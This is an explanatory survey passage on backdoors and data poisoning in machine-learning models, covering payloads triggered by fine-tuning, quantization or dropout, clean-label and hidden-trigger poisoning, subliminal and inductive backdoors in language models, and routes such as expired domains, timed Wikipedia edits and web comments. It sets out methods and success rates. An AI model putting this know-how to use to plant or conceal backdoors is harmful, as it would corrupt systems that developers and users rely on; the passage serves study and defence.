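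In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning as the alteration. They repeatedly simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning on a general dataset and adjusted the original parameters so that the payload would appear afterwards. They also added random noise to the parameters during training, which made the attack work with a wider range of fine-tuning methods. In one model, a brand name appeared in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after 2,000 steps on mathematics problems. It appeared in only 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions, which conflicted with the payload.

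Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attack, so Gloaguen and colleagues also fine-tuned a clean model for comparison. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the compromised model answered 94.7% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%, while the clean model answered 24.2%, up from 4.4%.

The attack's success varied with the user's fine-tuning choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. With their standard settings, a smaller model mentioned the brand in 43.6% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions. With a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, the rate was 8.8%. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reduced it to 0.6%. They tested no models larger than 3 billion parameters because simulating the fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power.

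Compression can also activate a payload. Users often shrink a model by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0, 0.5 and 1, then 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.5, so two different models can become identical when compressed. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) trained a model to misbehave, calculated how far each parameter could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the model to behave well within those limits. Quantizing the model undoes the retraining and restores the bad behaviour.

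They tested this on a model that writes computer code. At full precision, 82.6% of the compromised model's code was free of the four kinds of security flaw they checked for, compared with 70.5% for the original model, so a buyer comparing the two would have picked the compromised one as more secure. After one common form of compression, the compromised model's figure was 2.8%.

Each of these attacks targets a single kind of alteration. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, trained models to respond to compression, to pruning (deleting less important parameters) and to merging with another model. They counted a payload as activated if the attack success rate reached 20%, which happened in 137 of 156 combinations of model, payload and alteration. Before alteration, the rate was at most 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes activated the payload too, though they had not trained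 the models to respond to it. With one compression method, the success rate was either 16% or above 80%, depending on which sample texts the user had chosen to guide the rounding. They advise testing a model in the form people will use.

### Payloads that appear by chance

In *Don't Trigger Me!*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) made a backdoor that needs no trigger in the input. It uses dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off neurons, the units that each compute one number inside a network. They trained image classifiers normally except on some batches of images, where they switched off a chosen neuron and gave every image the attacker's label. They then left dropout running at a very low rate after training. Whenever dropout switched off the chosen neuron, the model gave the attacker's label to the image it was processing.

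If the attacker chooses $N$ neurons in one layer and dropout switches off each neuron with probability $R$, the chance that all of them go off together is $R^N$. With one neuron and a rate of 0.1%, that is one query in a thousand. The chance of at least one activation in $n$ queries is $1-(1-R^N)^n$. Salem and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Queries per image | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
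|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 92% |

The excess at 500 queries probably comes from how successes were counted. A tenth of the test images already belong to the attacker's class, and the measure appears to count those as successes from the first query. Adjusted for this, the formula predicts 45%, 80% and 93%, very close to the results.

With 50 chosen neurons and a rate of 10%, the formula gives a chance of $10^{-50}$ per query, which in practice means never. Salem and colleagues still recorded a 15% success rate in 5,000 queries on photographs of faces. Faces from the attacker's class and ordinary mistakes could again account for much of this, since a single wrong answer among thousands counts as a success.

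Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. As Salem and colleagues point out, an attacker who sets the seed and keeps track of the queries can predict when the next activation will occur. The attacker can then time a single query to coincide with it, or leave it for the next user.

Developers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition*, note that this leaves the backdoor inactive. For voice recognition, they instead pick a value that a chosen neuron takes for about one recording in a thousand, and train the network to identify those recordings as a person the attacker selects. Activation then depends on which recording is played. Replaying the same file would always give the same result, so a tester would need many different recordings.

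Even an ordinary trigger can work only some of the time in a language model, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. If the payload is five tokens long and each token has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the whole payload appears in about 59% of answers ($0.9^5$).

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Suppose the trigger gives the payload's first token a probability of 30% and a harmless token the other 70%. At a temperature of 1, the payload starts in 30% of answers. At 0.5, the software in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the payload's chance to about 16%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the payload never starts. A company that tests at zero and deploys at 1 could miss this backdoor even if its testers typed the exact trigger.

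### Backdoors without data poisoning

Many of these backdoors fall outside data poisoning in the strict sense, because an attacker who could only place examples in somebody else's training data could not create them:

| Backdoor | What sets off the payload | What the attacker controls | Possible through data alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | News from after the cut-off | Fine-tuning | Probably |
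| Wen and colleagues | The length of the input | Some fine-tuning examples | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | 500 inputs with the trigger | The model file, including its program logic | No |
| Imu and colleagues | The number of different trigger words | Post-training and the surrounding software | No |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | The user's fine-tuning | The whole training procedure | No |
| Egashira and colleagues | Compression | The model's parameters | No |
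| Salem and colleagues | A neuron switching off | Training, and dropout during use | No |

Xu and colleagues' attack is a borderline case of data poisoning. The attacker changes labels, but chooses which ones by watching the network's internal activations during training. An outsider who only supplied the data couldn't do that.

### What a test without failures proves

If a payload appears with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance that $n$ trials all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A tester who never sees the payload in $n$ trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 prompts.

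If a payload appears on average once in 100,000 answers, a test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it. If the model then gives ten million answers, the payload will appear about 100 times. Testers would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once, or 600,000 if their checks recognised only half of the payloads.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Testing a million prompts with today's date reveals little about a backdoor set for next year, and testing a model at full precision reveals little about its compressed version. The trials also aren't independent if the backdoor uses a counter. Someone who knew Ding and colleagues' trigger and sent 600 triggered inputs to one running copy of the classifier would almost certainly discover the backdoor. If the copy were reloaded after every 100 inputs, even 3,000 triggered inputs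 would probably reveal nothing.

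## Poison that looks like ordinary data

In research on poisoning, "covert" can mean that the poisoned data passes inspection or that the poisoned model passes tests, and an attack can achieve one without the other. Chen and colleagues' five mislabelled photographs left the face-recognition model's accuracy intact, but a reviewer could easily have spotted them. By contrast, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, trained a model on short answers that looked innocent but made it favour Ronald Reagan. When they asked the model directly about its favourite things, a second model judging the replies flagged a problem every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model.

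Whether poisoned data is caught also depends on how it is inspected. A reviewer may check each label, search for a suspicious phrase or look for what examples across the whole dataset have in common, and poison that passes one of these checks can fail another.

### Correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct to a person. This suits an attacker who can publish pictures but has no say in how others label them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did it by feature collision. A network's last layer sees only the internal activations of the layer before it, and two images that look quite different to a person can produce nearly the same activations there. The attacker looks for an image $p$ that does this:

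$\min_{p}\ \|\phi(p)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|p-b\|^2$

Here $x_t$ is the image the attacker wants the model to get wrong, say a particular fish, $b$ is an ordinary picture of a dog, and $\phi$ gives the activations before the last layer. The first term pulls the activations of $p$ towards those of the fish, the second keeps $p$ looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A person would correctly label $p$ "dog". To fit that label, training has to move the boundary between dogs and fish until $p$ is on the dog side. Because the fish has almost the same activations as $p$, it tends to end up on the dog side too.

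Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They caution that the attack can't generally be expected to succeed every time. Here, the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than there were training images, so it could fit practically any labels.

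When the researchers let training change every layer, one poisoned image was no longer enough, because the earlier layers learned to tell it from the target and the collision disappeared. To reach a success rate of about 60%, they needed about 50 poisoned images, each overlaid with the target at up to 30% opacity, which gives a reviewer more to notice.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a method that works on networks trained from scratch. It uses the gradient, the quantity that determines which way training nudges each parameter. If the attacker could insert the target image with the wrong label, its gradient would teach the model the error. Gradient matching makes correctly labelled images push the parameters in nearly the same direction:

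$\min_{\Delta}\ 1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_t),y_a),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i)\Big)$

Here $x_i$ are the images the attacker may alter, $y_i$ are their correct labels, $\Delta_i$ are the small changes to their pixels, and $y_a$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants for the target. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. Each step that helps the model fit the poisoned images then also moves it towards giving that wrong answer.

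Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and changed no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 255. A network newly trained on the altered collection misclassified the target 80% of the time. On a benchmark of smaller images, with 1% of them altered, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases when the network had the same design as the one used to make the poison. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Against one unrelated design, the attack succeeded in 8% of cases, or 35% when they used several designs at once to make the poison.

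Random cropping and flipping of the training images, a routine practice, also cut one version's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Geiping and colleagues recovered most of the loss by simulating those changes while making the poison. In a small test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a system they knew nothing about, the attacker's label became the model's first choice in only one run out of five, with pixel values changed by up to 32.

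### A trigger that the data never shows

A reviewer may spot an ordinary backdoor attack because the same odd patch appears in many of the images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the patch out of the training set. In one example, the poisoned images look like Scottish deerhounds and are labelled as deerhounds, but inside the network they resemble coffeepots with a small coloured square on them. In the feature-collision formula, $\phi(T(s))$ replaces $\phi(x_t)$, where $T(s)$ is a coffeepot picture $s$ with the trigger added. The attacker first reveals the square when using the trained model, which then classifies a coffeepot picture containing it as a deerhound.

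Across ten such pairs, a clean model classified 98.7% of triggered images correctly and a poisoned one 43.7%, though the poisoned model still classified 98.2% of images without the trigger correctly. Using the same number of mislabelled images with the square in plain view lowered accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. But Saha and colleagues' setup strongly favoured the attacker. The victim retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker also had, and 100 of the 900 training images for the class in the deerhound's role were poisoned. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, report that the attack fails on networks trained from scratch. Their own version, which uses gradient matching, works on such networks and in black-box tests.

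Text is harder to disguise than images, since an attacker can change a pixel by 3% but not a word. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues attacked a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They wanted it to label any text positive if it mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die". They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled them positive, and replaced the words of the title one by one with whichever words best preserved the effect on training. With 50 such examples among some 67,000, the model misclassified 49% of negative sentences containing the title as positive. The figure was 100% when the poisoned examples kept the title.

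A search for the title would find none of these examples. A person reading the examples might notice them, because many aren't fluent English and a sentence that calls something a waste of time is labeled positive. This is therefore hidden-trigger poisoning without clean labels.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) kept the payload as well as the trigger out of the pretraining data they poisoned. They intended the method to help a dataset's owner find out whether somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt as the trigger and a secret response as the payload, both random strings of tokens, then uses gradient matching to write other texts that teach a model to link them. Models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the link with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned.

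The headline figure, a probability below $10^{-55}$ that an innocent model would do as well, measures how sure the owner can be. It gives little indication of how reliably an attacker could produce a payload. The test checks whether each secret token is among the model's 20 likeliest, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. The probability of four hits out of four by luck is about $3\times10^{-14}$, so even a short response gives overwhelming evidence. The poison was gibberish, and a standard quality filter caught all of it.

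### Harmless facts that add up

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used readable training text in which no single item had anything wrong with it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The model began to act as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states.

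To demonstrate a poisoning attack, researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer is harmless and also true of other people, but in combination they identify Hitler. If each answer fitted one person in ten, and the answers were independent, ten of them would fit one person in ten billion. After fine-tuning on the 90 answers, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

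Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment in Bayesian terms:

$P(h\mid D)\propto P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data and $h$ is a way of behaving. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only obsolete bird names, so $P(D\mid h)$ is tiny for ordinary behaviour. The data fit equally well with a model that always acts as if it were the 19th century and one that does so only when asked about birds, so the choice between them depends on the prior $P(h)$. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century writers but probably nobody who writes like one only when discussing birds, which would favour the first behaviour. This is an explanation after the fact, and the researchers say they have no general theory that would predict what a new dataset will do.

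The researchers also gave the 90 answers a distinctive format, to serve as a trigger, and mixed them with ordinary instruction-following examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when the format appeared.

In what some researchers call an inductive backdoor, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. In the first film, set in 1984, the same actor plays a killer. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals. The connection had to come from what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning. A second experiment, which used number codes for American presidents, worked in some training runs and failed in others.

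Betley and colleagues tested no defences. Draganov and colleagues later ran the Hitler data through a filter that had information about the attack, and it removed every poisoned item with almost no false alarms. Individually harmless items can therefore still be detected as a group, at least by someone who knows what to look for.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

Subliminal learning leaves fewer signs of poisoning in the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation (2026)* summarises the original experiment, in which Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trained on the numbers and came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that this could happen by accident or be used by an attacker to poison a model. The attack was seriously limited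 because it worked only when the teacher and student started out as the same model.

Draganov and colleagues got past that limit by using ordinary answers instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Reagan, and to answer general requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or that another model judged at all favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like training data for concise writing. After training on a pro-Reagan set written by Gemma 3, another company's model, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers when asked for its favourite in various categories. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

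None of the 11 screening methods the researchers tried stopped the attack reliably. Having another model reword every answer reduced the rate from 80% to 60%. They call this effect marginal, which understates it for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, where the rate fell from 78% to 24%. Their tentative explanation is that models learn in pretraining to associate habits of wording with particular subjects. One answer in the pro-UK set began "Oh, love, how dreadful", which sounds British to a reader who knows the target. The researchers found the data innocuous but didn't test whether other human reviewers would.

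In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a stranger case, in which poisoned data took effect only after clean data was added. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and collected 5,000 lists of numbers from it, all in reply to a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists, written for users with other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

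A simple sum shows why clean data can do this. Suppose the model's tendency to speak German is $a + b$, where $a$ comes from being asked for numbers and $b$ from seeing the name Michael. The poisoned lists require only that $a+b=1$. Training tends to put most of that total on $a$, so no German appears on test questions, which don't ask for numbers. The clean lists also require $a=0$, which leaves $b=1$.

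The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. When Clarke and colleagues trained on 600 obsolete bird names addressed to Michael, at most 10% of replies to him sounded as if they were written in the 19th century. After they added 20,000 modern bird names addressed to other people, more than 70% of replies to Michael did.

### Where the harm lies

In feature collision, the harm can be traced to one bad example. Removing the altered dog from the training set should let the model recognise the fish again. Removing any one of the 90 biographical answers, by contrast, would probably change little. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 number lists are harmless as one training set but install a backdoor as part of another. In such cases the harm depends on the whole collection and on how a particular model generalises from it, so a reviewer could judge every item correctly and still approve a dangerous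 dataset.

A developer who distrusts a batch of data might train a test model on that batch alone, but with the German lists this test would find nothing. The term "poisoned example" still applies to such data because it refers to anything an attacker added or altered, whatever it looks like. A defender may therefore learn more from a record of who supplied the data than from the data itself.

### What the attacker must know or control

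Many of these attacks need knowledge of the victim's model or control of much of its fine-tuning data, and an outsider may have neither. How far this objection reaches varies by study:

| Study | Knowledge of the victim's model | Poisoned share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Design and parameters | One image in 1,801; about 50 images if all layers are retrained |
| Geiping and colleagues | Design | 0.05% of images on ImageNet |
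| Saha and colleagues | Design and parameters | 100 of 900 images in one category |
| Wallace and colleagues | Design | About 0.07% of examples |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Design, and how it splits text into tokens | Under 0.005% of tokens |
| Betley and colleagues | None of its parameters | All of it; 3% with the format as trigger |
| Draganov and colleagues | None | All of it; half in a version with a trigger |
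| Clarke and colleagues | Same starting model for the number lists, not for the bird names | About 5% of examples for the lists, 3% for the bird names |

The objection about knowledge is fair for the image attacks and the two attacks that rely on gibberish. It is weaker when companies build on public models, because anyone can download the parameters. The objection about control applies to Betley and colleagues' main experiments and even more to those of Draganov and colleagues, who found that 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. If the effect depends on the share of poisoned data, an attacker who controls only a small part of the data can achieve little. Clarke and colleagues needed only a small share, but the clean examples had to be of the same kind as the poison, and the effect did not appear when they were unrelated instructions. Someone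 who publishes a complete specialised dataset for others to use could meet all of these conditions.

Neither objection applies to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents with ordinary-looking technical prose. The attack used at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and no knowledge of the model's design. But the documents state the trigger and the command openly, so a search for either would find them.

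## Entry through web pages and public datasets

Hu and colleagues put their poisoned documents into the pretraining data themselves. An outside attacker would have to get them in through the public web, and developers discard most of what crawlers collect.

### From a web page to a training set

Few AI companies publish how they prepare their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of data preparation for a family of language models whose data and code are public. About three quarters of the models' pretraining tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, stores a copy of each one. Site owners can ask crawlers not to visit, and many now do.

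Ettinger and colleagues first extract the text from each page and throw away the layout code. Rules then remove pages from blocklisted sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols, repetition or common spam phrases. They then use a small classifier to identify each page's language and keep only the English pages.

Next come the duplicates. Exact copies go first, then near copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers. The usual measure of similarity is

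$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in the two pages. Two pages that share 90 sequences and have 10 each of their own score 90/110, or 82%. From each group of near copies, Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled one, so a later version of a page can displace an earlier one. A third pass cuts long passages that recur across pages. Finally, classifiers sort the pages by topic and score their quality. The training mix leaves out low-scoring pages and repeats some high-scoring ones.

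| Stage | Web documents left | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | 252.6 billion | The text of pages they own, can edit or can comment on |
| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion | The length, language and style of that text |
| Removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | How much the copies differ |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | How closely the text resembles what the classifier rates highly |

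An outsider can't choose which pages the crawler visits or change the filters. Publishing the same page a thousand times achieves little, since deduplication keeps only one copy. But crawling, filtering and deduplication don't check whether a page's content is true.

### Lists of addresses

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. Each user of such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses. Whoever controls an address at that point can replace the image that was there when the list was made. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning.

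The simplest way to take control of an address is to buy a domain name that its owner has let expire. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced those for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images, or the same share of COYO-700M. A budget of $1,000 went further, especially in older datasets:

| Dataset | Year of release | Images | Share on expired domains | Share for sale within $1,000 |
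|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

A new dataset isn't safe either. The COYO-700M figure is from the day the dataset was released. Collecting the images had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in that time.

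Poisoning an old list matters only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering every image request with an error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

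The attacker controls the pictures but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose captions that already contained a word such as "apple" and belonged to images on domains for sale. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of those images with one unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model gave the picture the attacker's label in six of ten attempts. In a second test, also with 1,000 replaced images per target, a filter for explicit content wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. Each set of 1,000 was about 0.00025% of the dataset. Both attacks cause specific errors that the attacker chooses, so each further target would need its own set of images.

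The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The dataset's compilers publish a hash for each image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets adopted hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program.

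Many datasets still don't use this check, partly because it discards so much usable data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Many site owners had probably resized or recompressed their pictures. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the images still available, nearly all of them harmless. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. A peer reviewer objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections, which seems a fair answer.

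Like a signature on a model file, a matching hash is no help if the picture was already poisoned when the compilers saw it.

### Edits that a snapshot preserves

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead offers regular copies, called snapshots, of every article. Editors undo half of all vandalism within about five minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it.

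That program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. An attacker has to edit the article before the program copies it, but an edit made too early may be reversed first. About 32% of reversals take more than an hour, which leaves some room for error. The researchers estimated that, with edits timed to balance these two risks, malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Across 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

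The researchers estimated the 6.5% figure from 18 months of editing records and changed no articles. They expect account blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below it. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and someone interested in a single article could try repeatedly.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't time an edit. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so about $1-2.5/24$, or 90%, of the articles would be protected. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. That would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

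Wikipedia also matters less to large English models than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, a 2018 language model, but only about 0.04% of the training tokens for Olmo 3, which used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Developers working in languages with less text online still depend on it heavily.

### Comments on other people's pages

Comment sections let strangers add text to pages they don't own, across far more of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would reach a training set:

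$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$

The three factors are the share of crawled pages with comments, the share of inserted comments that survive text extraction, and the share of those that survive filtering. Out of a million crawled pages, 34,000 have comments. The inserted text survives extraction on about 24,400 of them and filtering on about 1,340, or 0.13% of all crawled pages.

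Graf and colleagues used saved pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments with their own poison texts, which averaged 37.5 words, and applied the Olmo 3 filters. The rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest. In total, 5.5% of the poisoned pages survived, not much less than the 7.2% that survived with their original comments. The results of filtering seem to depend mainly on the rest of the page. That would also explain why repeatedly rewording the comments, with feedback from the filters, didn't noticeably improve their survival.

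The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for a real attack because it doesn't account for comments that websites reject as spam or moderators delete before the crawler arrives. Only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would reach roughly 0.03%.

The third factor could also be very different for another developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran deliberately false technical prose through copies of three public pipelines. One kept 0.1% of it, another 13.0% and the third 50.8%. The pipelines removed the false prose because of its format, and treated genuine technical documentation in much the same way.

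Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection, which is 0.067%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Filtering and the removal of duplicates leave about 4% of the crawled pages, so poisoned comments could appear in a much larger share of the final collection than 0.13%, perhaps around 1%. To reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which means billions of pages in a crawl of this size. The Wikipedia figure also counts every article, but Carlini and colleagues' attack reaches at most 6.5% of the English ones.

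The number of attempts is a better measure of feasibility. Graf and colleagues cite a finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to install a backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need about 186,000 crawled pages to get 250 into the training set. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, and the attacker could skip the rest. Automated posting could easily cover that many pages, or several times as many if the true rate is lower.

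Advertisements, which also put a stranger's text on other people's pages, were useless for planting poisoned text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in any of them, because pages load advertisements only when opened in a browser. When they opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and the little text outside those frames didn't come from advertisers.

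Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another remained in 65% of documents, but a rare trigger string remained in only 7%. Rewriting could therefore stop many backdoors while leaving ordinary false claims in place.

### What poisoned comments did to models

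To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues wrote texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into pretraining data. They then gave the models pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded which one each model found more probable. Clean models preferred the attacker's company in 51% to 57% of cases. The table gives the change due to poisoning, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour:

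| Parameters | 0.1% of tokens poisoned, before | 0.1%, after | 0.001% of tokens poisoned, before | 0.001%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

The smaller dose worked better on larger models before fine-tuning, but little of the effect remained in the two largest models afterwards. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a change of two or three points may be noise.

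The poisoned text in the table was formatted as a conversation, with "user" and "assistant" labels that a filter could easily spot. When the labels were removed, making the text look more like an ordinary comment, the 0.1% dose shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards.

These doses would also take many comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens. If a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, the smaller dose equals some 10,000 comments and the larger one a million. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, even 0.001% would take more than a million comments. So Graf and colleagues have shown that comments could plausibly get into a training set, but their evidence that the comments would change a finished assistant's opinions is much weaker.

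Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls to find and examine new comments. Removing all comments would be the most thorough option, but it would also delete useful discussion. Websites could require accounts, limit how often people post and flag repetitive comments. WordPress, a system for running websites, is used on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there would protect many of these pages.

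### Code repositories and shared hubs

Public code is another large source that strangers can write to. Olmo 3's public code comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, and makes up 6.9% of the pretraining tokens. Ettinger and colleagues repeat this code about three times on average, so a poisoned file would typically appear in training more than once.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether filters would catch bad code from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three reviewers found defects in 109 of 164 code samples, including broken logic and calls to functions that don't exist. But 93.6% of the code passed the public filters of StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed, and nearly all of this code was. StarCoder2's training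 data comes from repositories, so someone would first have to upload the code to one. A tool for uploading it already exists, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the tool's output reaches training sets.

The researchers documented one case of text passing all the way from a website into a public training set. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense. Common Crawl stored 36 pages from one such maze in two of its 2025 crawls, and one of them ended up in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. That is close to the 3% survival rate the researchers had measured with their own copy of FineWeb's filters. Common Crawl also stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain in 2026. Nepenthes exists mainly to waste crawlers' time, so its page is only a borderline case of attempted poisoning, but it shows that unwanted text can get through a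 real pipeline.

Developers also download finished datasets and models from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. This can be an easier route for attackers than the open web, because a developer may use an uploaded dataset without the filtering that crawled pages go through. A poisoned model can carry its backdoor into every product built on it. In *File checksums*, a thread on the site, jwkirchenbauer asked how to verify a large download, and a staff member replied that each file's name in storage is its hash. As with the image lists, a matching hash rules out only tampering after the hash was recorded.

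### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains for poisoning. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The smaller dataset had one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

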